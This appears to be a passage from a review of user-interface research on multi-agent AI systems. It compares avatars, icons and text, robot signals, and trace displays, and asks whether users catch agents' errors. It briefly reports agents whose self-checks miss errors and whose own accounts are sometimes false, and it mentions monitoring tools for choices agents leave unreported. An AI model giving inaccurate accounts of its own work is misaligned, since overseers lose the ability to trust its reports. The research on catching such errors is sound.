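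A warning triangle beside a hotel price doesn't show the traveller what is wrong with the price. The hotel might have raised it, the agent might have found it on an outdated page, or the price might be incomplete. A written note such as "$420 for three nights, taxes unknown because the agent never opened the final page" explains what is uncertain and why. Text can also state conditions that have no familiar icon, such as "refundable until Friday".

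Many interfaces combine visual cues with written explanations. For example, the redesigned trace that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested pairs written requirements with icons for "completed", "unknown" and "contradicted". Designers still have to decide which information to show visually and which to put in writing.

### Can a picture convey what an agent does?

*Who Did What?* (Rapp, Feick and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of text and visual cues in a multi-agent system. It first tests whether an avatar can convey an agent's speciality.

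Researchers designed ten avatars for common office tasks and one with no speciality, with help from 12 outside researchers and an image generator. All were grey, faceless figures, so that people would notice the coloured objects around them. The avatar for generating ideas had a light bulb in a thought bubble, and the one for finding information held a magnifying glass over a book.

The researchers then recruited 100 people, 91 of whom gave usable answers, to rate how well each avatar fitted each of ten areas of expertise. Six of the ten specialist avatars scored higher for their intended area than for any other. These six stood for generating ideas, finding facts, learning about a topic, analysing data, giving guidance and checking work against rules. Ratings ran from −1 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The light bulb averaged 0.92 for ideas, while a pair of scales averaged 0.49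 for guidance.

The other four avatars were harder to tell apart. The avatar for summarising, a figure holding several long documents and one short one, scored slightly higher for improving a text (0.58) than for summarising it (0.51). The avatar for automation never averaged more than 0.26 for any area. Rapp and colleagues suggest that objects such as sheets of paper and laptops are too generic. A coordinating agent might be just as hard to draw, because there is no familiar symbol for dividing up work and combining the results.

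### Avatars and text in a working system

In the second experiment, 121 people (after exclusions) used a working chat system with four specialised agents and a fifth for small talk and error messages. The specialists had four of the most recognisable avatars from the first experiment. Each person completed four office tasks, such as comparing two planned features of a green-living app and recommending one. The researchers assigned each person to one of four displays.

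| | Low detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Names the agents involved (31 people) | Names the agents and gives the purpose of each (32 people) |
| Avatars | One merged avatar beside the whole answer (28 people) | A separate avatar beside each agent's contribution (30 people) |

Participants rated how well the display explained the system's answers, how much they trusted the system and how demanding the work was. Ratings did not differ significantly between the displays on any question (all p > 0.10), although the researchers had predicted that avatars would do better than text on all three measures.

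They also interviewed 20 of the participants, five from each group, and found more support for the separate avatars. One person said the avatars let them go straight to the relevant reply when they needed fresh ideas. People who saw the merged avatar tended to treat it as decoration. The detailed text made some people more aware that several agents were involved, but others ignored it, and one couldn't tell whether it was part of the answer. Most people who saw the brief text thought they were talking to a single agent.

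### Why the result does not show that the two are equal

Each group had about 30 people, so a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect was close to large (at least about d = 0.74). The experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. Rapp and colleagues compared all four groups at once on each question. Pooling the two text groups and comparing them with the two avatar groups, also pooled, would have put about 60 people on each side and made a moderate difference easier to detect.

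The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "a difference" and "no difference". On five of the six workload scales, the results were at least 15 times more likely if the displays did not differ. That ratio was only 2.3 for whether the display was useful for the task and 2.8 for whether it helped people judge the system's accuracy. By convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. The ratios also depend on how large a difference the researchers assume in advance, and they used the software's default setting. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that avatars and text demanded similar effort, but only weak evidence that they were equally useful for judging accuracy.

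All these measures are self-ratings. Participants never had to identify which agent had supplied a particular fact or find an error. A display could have improved comprehension without changing how people rated it, or the reverse.

The interviews are a little closer to a test of comprehension, because the researchers asked people whether they felt they had one chat partner or several. People who saw separate avatars described the agents' distinct contributions most clearly, although some still thought of the system as one agent with "different personalities". But this version also put each agent's part of the answer in a separate message, so plain headings such as "Ideas" and "Data analysis" might have helped just as much.

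One participant trusted the system more with separate avatars because "if all the angles check out", the answer was probably true. But separate avatars can make agents look like independent experts even when they all run on the same language model, as these did, and could easily share the same mistake.

### Predicting what a robot will do next

Research on robots provides stricter tests. People watch a robot give a signal, then say what it means or what the robot will do next, and researchers can mark the answer right or wrong. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between explaining a robot's reasoning, its view of its surroundings and its plans. The experiments on robot signals mostly cover plans and simple conditions such as an error. They don't test whether a light or gesture can convey reasoning.

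In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot. Each person watched ten clips and chose the robot's next action from six options, such as turning left or letting a pedestrian go first. With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, roughly what guessing would produce. Accuracy was about 44% when the robot signalled with its body, for example by leaning or crouching, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with written words.

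The test itself gave words part of their advantage. The robot's sign read "TURNING LEFT", and one of the possible answers was "Turn Left", so people only had to match the two. The videos also enlarged the sign. On a real street, people might be too far away to read it or not know the language, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that videos may exaggerate how well words work. The experiment does show that most people won't reliably work out what an unfamiliar movement or light means.

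People's confidence did not match their accuracy. Those who saw no signal were almost always wrong but rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body movement roughly tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to 4.2. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when the robot gave the same message in two explicit forms, such as text and lights, although the second form did not improve accuracy. Showing a green tick next to the word "Done" in an agent's display might likewise make users more confident without giving them any new information.

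The researchers also tested contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot leaned left. People who saw these were less confident than people who saw matching signals, but no less confident than people who saw no signal. In the trip example, a green tick beside "taxes not checked" would create a similar conflict, and a user might not treat it as a warning.

### Lights compared with speech and gestures

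*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to signal. One was a strip of coloured lights around its base, and the other was a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. Online, 97 people watched videos, and 139 visitors to a Munich museum saw the real robot. The figures below combine the two settings and show how many people chose the intended meaning from six options.

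| Message | Lights | Speech, gestures and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for attention | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |
| Path blocked | 77% | 54% |

Lights did worst at signalling a turn. The robot swept a yellow light along the strip, based on a car's indicators, but most people didn't recognise the signal on a robot. The red error light did much better because people already associate red with faults and warnings. The paper concludes that lights are "equally effective" for simple states such as errors, but speech and gestures did better than lights in its own figures for the error message.

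The answer options probably explain part of the lights' apparent success in the blocked-path case. None of the six options was "the path is blocked", and the intended answer was that an error had occurred. Someone who heard the robot ask them to clear the obstacle could reasonably have chosen "tried to get attention" instead.

The robot also used a pulsing red light for both the error and the blocked path. People who saw it knew that something was wrong, but they needed the spoken message to learn that they could fix it by moving an obstacle. A red icon on the trip screen would have the same weakness if it could mean either that the payment had failed or that the airline needed a passport number.

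People interpreted 65% of messages correctly online but only 35% in person at the museum, averaged over both kinds of signal. Accuracy fell most for lights. The museum visitors watched in groups, from different angles and with more distractions. An icon that works in a quiet test on a large screen may also do worse on a phone in a busy station, although nobody has tested this with software agents.

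The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from speech alone. When the researchers removed speech from the blocked-path message and kept the gestures, the share of people who chose "error" fell from 54% to 28%. This suggests that the words strongly influenced people's answers, at least for that message.

### Icons that people interpret in their own words

People understand a signal more easily when they have a list of possible answers, because they can rule out meanings that don't fit. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) asked 315 people over 65 to describe in their own words what a robotic cat was trying to tell them. The cat could meow, purr or show icons on a small screen on its collar. The researchers described nine situations and showed some people the icons, played others the sounds, and gave the rest both. Flashing lights accompanied every signal.

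Across the nine situations, a median of 70% of people understood the message with an icon but no sound, compared with 41% with sound but no icon and 62% with both. Adding cat sounds to the icons generally made the messages harder to understand. For the medicine reminder, 85% understood a picture of pills, but only 62% did when the cat also meowed.

Sounds worked well when the situation supplied most of the meaning. When the cat purred while someone was petting it, 88% of people understood the purr without an icon. When the cat started the exchange, people needed a picture of the object it was referring to. Software agents also often interrupt users, for example to ask for approval, and a chime alone would give the traveller little idea why.

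Designers can misjudge a cue that seems obvious to them. The cat was supposed to greet people who picked it up, but no more than 13% understood this with any combination of signals, and most thought it was expressing enjoyment. In an earlier version, a flashing blue light accompanied the medicine reminder, and all four members of a focus group associated the light with a medical emergency.

People interpreted the signals better in a second round without being told the right answers, and they improved more with icons than with only sounds. Regular users of an agent could probably learn a small set of icons too. Chi and colleagues warn that people would struggle to keep track of too many icons. Their experiment did not include written messages, so it shows that some icons work well without instruction, but not that they work better than words.

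### Putting a cue on the thing it refers to

Unlike a caption, a highlight can point to an object. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026) tested how much a cue's location matters. People tend to assume that a robot can see as widely as they can, but the robot in this experiment had a field of view of only about 54 degrees. Forty-one people wore headsets that added virtual objects to the room and judged whether the robot could see various tools on a table.

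People were more accurate with each of the four designs than with no cue. They were most accurate with the design that put virtual blocks on the table to mark the edges of the robot's view, although they took longer to interpret it. Their confidence was high in every condition and did not differ significantly, even though they made the most mistakes with no cue. The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of putting cues on the table, because people always saw those designs last, after practising with the others.

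Cues on objects can also draw attention away from everything else. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people work alongside a four-legged robot in a mock search-and-rescue task. Some wore glasses that drew the robot's position and planned path onto the room, while the others saw the same information on a phone map. The researchers paused the task three times to ask about the robot and the surroundings.

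People with the glasses did better than people with the phone on the most basic questions about the robot, which tested whether they had perceived it at all. But the glasses did not help people understand what the robot was doing, predict what it would do next, or become more aware of hazards in the room. Eye tracking suggested that this may be because people with the glasses spent less time looking at a map but gave that attention to the virtual markings instead of the room.

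Highlights on a web page could have the same effect, although this is an inference from a physical task. If an agent highlights "$420" on the hotel's page, the traveller will find the price faster but may be less likely to read the small print beneath it, which says "taxes and fees not included".

### Visual and spoken feedback in shared control

Words did much better than lights on Spot, but a visual cue can match words if it clearly points to one thing. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people moved objects with a robot arm. Each person steered with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. A screen could show the guess by drawing a box around the object, or a voice could name it. More detailed versions also gave the robot's confidence in several possible objects.

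The robot's guess was right more of the time when it gave any of the four kinds of feedback than when it gave none, because people could notice a wrong guess and adjust their steering. The guess also changed less often. There was no significant difference between visual and spoken feedback, or between the simple and detailed versions, but a study of 25 people could have missed a modest one.

A box around a cup and the word "cup" both identify the object without explanation, but a sweeping yellow light means "turning left" only to someone who knows the convention. This may be why visual feedback compared well with speech here but not in the experiments with lights.

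The experiment's only evidence on whether people understood the robot comes from their own ratings, because the steering measurements don't show this. People said that visual feedback helped them understand the robot's plan more than speech did and made them trust it more. Detailed speech was especially unpopular, and one participant found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". People can glance at a screen when it suits them instead of having to listen as the robot speaks.

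### Preferences and understanding can differ

In *eXplainMR*, a 2025 study of ultrasound training, trainees preferred visual cues to text with the same message. Rapp and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert in which people without expertise often preferred visual explanations despite interpreting them less accurately than text.

Expertise may affect whether visual or written explanations work better. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) tested people's understanding and asked for their opinions. People with more expertise understood a written explanation better than a graph, but the study found no such difference among the other participants. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), a study of conversational search assistants, people found answers equally useful on average whether the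 explanations were written or visual. They rated the answers as more useful when there was no explanation.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people said they understood and trusted an AI more when a language model's written explanation was added to charts of how the AI had reached its decisions. These self-reports don't show that people read the charts more accurately.

### Matching the form to the information

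The experiments support presenting different kinds of information in different forms. The evidence on location and next actions comes from experiments with robots, so applying it to software agents is an inference.

| Information | Form that seems to suit it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent did something | An avatar or icon with a distinctive object, beside that agent's work | People recognised six of ten avatars; better attribution is inferred from interviews |
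| Where the agent is acting | A highlight or marker on the thing itself | Tested with robots |
| Whether something is wrong | A familiar colour, with words for what is wrong | Red light tested; combination with words inferred |
| What the agent will do next | Words, or a marker on the target if there is one | Tested with robots |
| Why the agent did it | Words | Inferred |
| How uncertain the agent is, and about what | A short note, perhaps with a colour or number | Mostly inferred |

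These studies give little support to the claim that people take in visual cues at a glance. Cohen's and Schreiter's experiments measured whether people understood a signal, not how quickly, and the most accurate markers for a robot's field of view took longer to interpret. An icon probably saves time once people know what it means, but an unfamiliar one may take longer to understand than two plain words.

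None of the experiments covered here tested whether an icon could convey a reason. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of text and graphs by Wang, Ma and colleagues, but only the layout of the graphs was visual, and the reasons were still written in words.

Uncertainty can be shown visually or in writing. The uncertainty display that helped Mercado's participants reject wrong plans used both wedges and written notes, so we can't tell which of them helped. Belsare's detailed visual display showed the robot's confidence in each object as colours and numbers, and it did not consistently improve performance or trust. A figure such as "60%" gives only the amount of doubt, while a note such as "Hotel taxes not checked" gives its source, which the traveller can act on.

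Visual and written warnings both need something to trigger them. If an interface marks only the prices that a program has flagged as doubtful, the traveller may assume that an unmarked price is safe. A hotel total that reads "not found" by default avoids this problem because it needs no trigger.

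## Whether seeing the process helps users catch mistakes

A line like "Hotel total including taxes: not found" lets the traveller check the result without following the agent's steps. Other designers would show the steps that led to the $832 total, because the user might spot a mistake in the step where it happened. Two research programmes tested these approaches in 2026, and their findings about diagrams seem to conflict. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarised an agent's runs as flowcharts, people caught fewer wrong answers than with either of two other summaries. But when Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, added a diagram of the run to a chat window, people judged the agent's work correctly about twice as often.

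### What users missed in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI with its ordinary trace and ran three assigned tasks at once. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna appetisers and ten of twelve answers about aquarium passes.

The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two. Suppose an adult's day ticket costs A, the five-year-old's costs C, the passes cost P in total, and the two-year-old gets in free. The saving is then

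saving = 4 × (2A + C) − P

With invented prices of A = $40, C = $30 and P = $250, the family would save 4 × $110 − $250 = $190. In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. If it guessed $25, it would report a saving of $170, which looks as believable as $190. Only three people noticed that the agent had estimated the price, and none of them found the right answer.

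The agent also made choices that the request had left open. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and a $5 difference in the adult price changes the saving by $40, because the formula counts that price eight times. The three people who noticed the changing prices disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

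Some people noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes one explanation for such decisions, which is that people accept an AI's output when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents mostly by spot-checking and rules of thumb. If effort is the obstacle, a shorter and better organised display should help people catch more errors.

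### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise a finished run. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. The table shows how each summary might present the hotel in the trip example.

| Summary | What it contains | Trip example |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions, joined by arrows in the order they happened | Search hotels → compare prices → choose hotel |
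| Citations | A short text whose underlined phrases open screenshots | "The hotel costs $420 for three nights", linked to the search page |
| Requirements and assumptions | A checklist of what must be true of the result, and a list of choices the agent made along the way | "Total under $900", with a tick; "Assumes that $420 includes taxes" |

Participants judged three answers, two of them wrong, with each summary and could always open the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

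| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People judged both right and wrong answers most accurately when they saw the list of requirements and assumptions, so the list did not simply make them more suspicious. But each type of summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the list may have had easier ones. Participants could also reply that they had too little information to judge. The researchers counted this reply as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other summaries.

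People also spent over two minutes longer per answer with the requirements, and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They may have caught more errors because the requirements directed them to the evidence, or because they found the requirements confusing and had to look elsewhere. One participant said the context felt "very torn apart". If the flowchart and the requirements were equally good, a gap at least as large as 9 versus 15 of 23 would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

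### "The process looked reasonable"

People who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves. Others were reassured that there was evidence, though they sometimes hadn't opened all the screenshots.

These explanations came from the participants, so they don't prove that the look of the process caused the mistakes. But a reasonable-looking process is a poor guide to whether an answer is right if wrong answers often come with one too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 80% of those that end in a wrong one. An answer with a reasonable-looking process is then right 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54% of the time,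 compared with 50% for all answers. The user may still feel that they have checked the answer, and fluent reasoning text can have a similar effect.

Suppose a line like "Child's ticket price: not found" appears in 5% of runs with right answers and 50% of runs with wrong ones. If right and wrong runs are equally common, an answer with that line is wrong 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 91% of the time. One participant preferred the requirements because they showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two summaries gave an impression of confidence.

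Seeing the process was still useful in some cases. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant noticed that the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer. Others became suspicious when the agent approached a task differently than they would have.

### A combined display

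The third study combined these ideas in a new display, which listed requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web.

In this study, accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the other display. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

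The higher confidence in wrongly accepted answers stands out beside people's ratings for their other judgements, on the same scale from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. That doubt can prompt someone to look again before they pay. This difference in confidence disappeared with the combined display. The averages for wrongly accepted answers rest on only 11 judgements per display, so their exact size is uncertain.

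People took 230 seconds on average to reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12). The paper reports that people found errors faster with the new display, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no gain in speed.

### What a tick is worth

The ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers marked each requirement by hand with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, based on the agent's own account even where it was false. If the trip assistant reported a total of $832, "Total under $900" would get a green tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

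Having an agent check its own work does not fully solve this problem. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. When an agent's check reported an error, there was one about 93% of the time. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong results, and when they reported no error, the result was right only 52% of the time. That last figure depends on how often the agent is right before checking. At the same detection rates, an agent that starts out right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time when its check found no error. A reported error is therefore worth taking seriously, but a report of no error gives users much less information.

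It is better to base a tick on the web page itself. The software in *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) learns from an agent's earlier failures which conditions to check before and after an action, such as whether a form shows the right number of passengers. For the hotel, a condition could be "Before booking, the page shows a total that includes taxes". A language model compares a screenshot with each condition. If the condition isn't met, the agent retries the step up to three times. If it still fails, it tells the user where and why. Seven of nine users agreed that these messages helped them understand what the agent had done or where it had gone wrong, and the other two were neutral. The study did not measure whether people caught more errors.

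The list of assumptions was also made by hand. To produce one automatically, software would have to recognise which of an agent's many small choices could change the result. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find important choices the agent didn't mention and point to evidence the user can check.

### How Trace2Flow turns a trace into a graph

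Wu and colleagues built Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph in three stages. Each box is a step, and an arrow shows that one step depends on another, for example because it uses the other's output.

1. It matches the tool calls in the trace to known types of operation, such as listing the files in a folder, and keeps an example of what each one returned.
2. A language model reads the user's prompt, the trace and the matched operations, and writes a compact description of the steps and the data that passes between them.
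3. Ordinary code converts this description into boxes and arrows. It checks that every step mentioned exists and that each output fits the step that receives it. If a check fails, the model gets one more attempt.

The checks in the third stage can find a broken arrow, but they don't test whether a well-formed graph matches what the agent did. To help check this, users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run the step again. Wu and colleagues refined the software on the same tasks they used in their experiment, so the results don't show how people would cope with a faulty graph.

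The 20 participants all used agents at least weekly. In each session, they read a work scenario and a prompt that someone else had written, watched a replay of a real run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In half of the 46 sessions, they had only a chat window with a checklist of the agent's progress, its final answer and any files or spreadsheets it had produced. In the other half, they also had the graph.

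People understood the run better with the graph. They answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57% without it, and recalled 94% of the agent's main steps instead of 78%. Their self-rated understanding also rose, from 3.88 to 4.47 out of 5, which in this case was consistent with the measured improvement.

### Results by task

Participants judged the agent's work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and people, but its size varied by task.

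| Task | Error | Chat only | Chat and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | The agent took a fictional place for one in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organise a list of books | The prompt didn't ask for a separate sheet of non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

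Half of the total gain came from the news task, where the graph had two branches that visibly led to the wrong places. In the book task, one participant saw branches for the first two sheets and concluded, "There should be a third branch." In both tasks, the mistake was in the prompt, and the agent had followed it. A graph can help users find errors in their own instructions if they remember what they wanted.

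The only visible sign of the error in the reviews task was that the graph had no arrow from the old reviews to the step that added new ones. Four of the six people who had the graph did not notice this. The graph for the job applicants task showed a sensible process, and the reader still had to recognise that a location in one CV was invented. One person who accepted the result had seen three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the task had worked.

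People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the spreadsheet. They were then right in 11 of 13 sessions with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so these figures don't show how much the comparison itself helped.

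### Every case contained an error

Wu and colleagues chose runs with errors so that participants would have something to find. "The agent failed" was therefore the correct judgement in all 46 sessions. As with the DiLLS experiment, we can't tell whether participants judged better or were just more suspicious.

Two observations suggest that some of the improvement was real, though each task had only five or six sessions with each display. First, the graph added four correct judgements for the news articles but only one for the job applicants, whereas greater suspicion alone should have raised rejections about equally for every task. Second, of the participants who found the errors in the news and book tasks, 70% said that the graph had helped them notice. An experiment that mixed good and bad runs would show whether the graph improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious.

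### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that the errors were of different kinds. A graph can reveal a missing step, a wrong branch or data the agent never used, but not a wrong fact inside a step. In Grunde-McLaughlin's second study, one flowchart task was to find a link to the version of the dog genome that was current in May 2020. A flowchart of searching for the genome, opening a page and copying a link would look the same whether or not the agent had picked the right version. The Yellowstone answer was missing a step, and the flowchart helped at least one person.

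The comparisons also differed. Wu and colleagues compared a chat that included a graph with the same chat without one, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a flowchart with two other summaries and gave everyone the full trace. The two findings are compatible, because a graph could be better than no summary and still be worse than a list of requirements. Trace2Flow's graph also contained the inputs and outputs of every step, which the chat didn't show, so a plain text log with the same details might have produced some of the same gain.

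Third, the arrows in Grunde-McLaughlin's flowcharts showed the order of the steps, while those in Trace2Flow showed which steps depended on which. A chart of the order would not show the error in the reviews task, because the agent did read the old reviews before adding the new ones. In the trip example, a chart of the order would show a flight search, a payment, a hotel search and a booking, which all seem sensible. A graph of dependencies would show that no hotel price feeds into the flight payment, so the agent pays $412 before checking whether the whole trip fits the budget. Neither diagram would show that the $420 leaves out taxes.

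### Showing the evidence for right and wrong answers

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) avoided the problem of having only faulty runs. Its display picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and searches in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In 96 runs analysed beforehand, only about a quarter of the agent's steps were needed to check the answer. In one example, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could correct the location directly on the page.

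Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four right and four wrong, and could correct any they thought were wrong. They used HANSEL for half the answers and a chat with source links for the other half. Both offered a step-by-step record.

| | Chat with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct response when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
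| Average time for a correct response | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People did slightly better on both kinds of answer, as they would if their judgement had improved, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). They also took less time, and that difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Their confidence rose by more than a point. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. This resembles the "reasonable process" explanation, although these people were looking at web pages instead of a flowchart.

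HANSEL can only select from pages the agent visited, so it would not include the last page of the hotel's booking site. But because its pages are live, the traveller could click through from the search page to the final price, which a screenshot would not allow.

### When the result passes every check

Checking the result instead of the process works only if the checks can expose the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

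One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this. A better test is to enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund. The total should be zero, but the faulty program would return $50.

In 40 of the 71 cases, people tested something specific to the task's requirements, and they fixed the defect in 26 of them. In the other 31 cases, they made only general checks or none, and they fixed the defect in two. Some of this gap probably reflects skill, because advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. In five cases, people's tests produced output that exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise what the output meant.

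Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

For the trip, confirming that $412 and $420 add up to less than $900 is a general check. Comparing the $420 with the price on the hotel's last page could expose the mistake.

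## Whether users need to see the separate agents

A traveller who finds the missing $85 may want to know which agent overlooked it. If the coordinating agent had handed the hotel booking to a separate hotel agent, the interface could name each agent and show the hotel agent's "$420 for three nights" on one line and the coordinating agent's total of $832 on another. Or it could give a single account of the trip, in which "the assistant" found a flight and a hotel and got the total wrong.

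Supporters of showing each agent want users to be able to trace a claim to the agent that made it and to see when agents disagree. Suppose another agent had checked the hotel and returned $505, which includes the taxes. If the coordinating agent still used $420, a traveller who read only its summary would not learn about the other price. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), 13 developers at Microsoft pictured their systems as "teams" of agents with different roles, which fits this view.

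Others regard the division of labour as an engineering detail. A developer could merge the hotel agent into the coordinating agent without changing the flight, the hotel or the price. The position paper *Large language models miss the multi-agent mark* argues that many systems called multi-agent lack the autonomy and social interaction that the term traditionally implies. Showing the parts of such a system as a team of characters would make them look more independent than they are. The summaries in MUSE describe stages of the work instead of agents.

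Naming an agent also doesn't tell the user where its information came from. "The hotel agent found $420" doesn't show whether the price came from the search page or the final one. A single account can report a disagreement without naming any agents, as in "Two prices found, $420 and $505". Names are more useful when the agents differ in a way that matters to the user. If the flight-search agent belonged to a company that earns commission from one airline, the traveller would have a reason to question its recommendation but not the calendar check.

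### Five interfaces to the same kind of system

Pareek, Govers and Kollerup explored what users want in a study for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants looked for information and solved logic problems using five interfaces to a multi-agent system, each with a different combination of choices about what to reveal.

People weighed the benefit of seeing more of the process against the effort of following it. The level of detail that suited them, which the researchers describe as a "Goldilocks" level, depended on the task, the interface, and the person's expertise and general trust in AI.

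The study was qualitative, so it can explain why people wanted more or less detail, but it can't show which interface would help them catch the most errors. If people who readily trust AI are content to see less, an interface that follows their preference will hide the most detail from the users who are least inclined to check the agents' work.

Some products have only one face or voice for all their agents. In *One Body, Many Minds*, Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a social robot to explore how a single body could signal the agents behind it, for example when one hands over to another. Their suggestions are based on experts' opinions, so they don't show whether ordinary users would notice such signals.

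### The catch-22 that one builder described

*So There's a Catch-22 Here*, an interview study by Naik and colleagues, takes its title from a problem that one of the 13 builders raised. An organisation needs to see what the agents are doing before it can trust them with its business over the long term. But when it first considers such a system, it mainly wants to know whether the system works at all, and the builder said people would first say "prove it". Builders therefore have little reason to make the agents visible early on, and organisations ask for visibility only after they have come to depend on the agents.

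Another interviewee said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. For the traveller, that is the $917 bill, and by then it is too late to start recording which agent did what. If the builder is right, developers should keep a full record of the agents from the first run, even if the interface hides it until someone asks. But the catch-22 is one person's account of how organisations adopt software, and the interviews don't show how common it is.

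The interviewees also disagreed about how to show agents. One would use a group chat when agents converse and a graph when they pass work through a fixed process. The builder who described the catch-22 objected that an interface doesn't have to be a chat just because agents exchange messages. Another complained that agents "talk a lot", which makes a run hard to follow, and wanted to jump to particular points in the conversation.

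Arranging the trip is more like a fixed process than a conversation. A chat between the agents would be mostly requests and replies, and the traveller would have to read through them to find the hotel price.

### Finding the agent that failed

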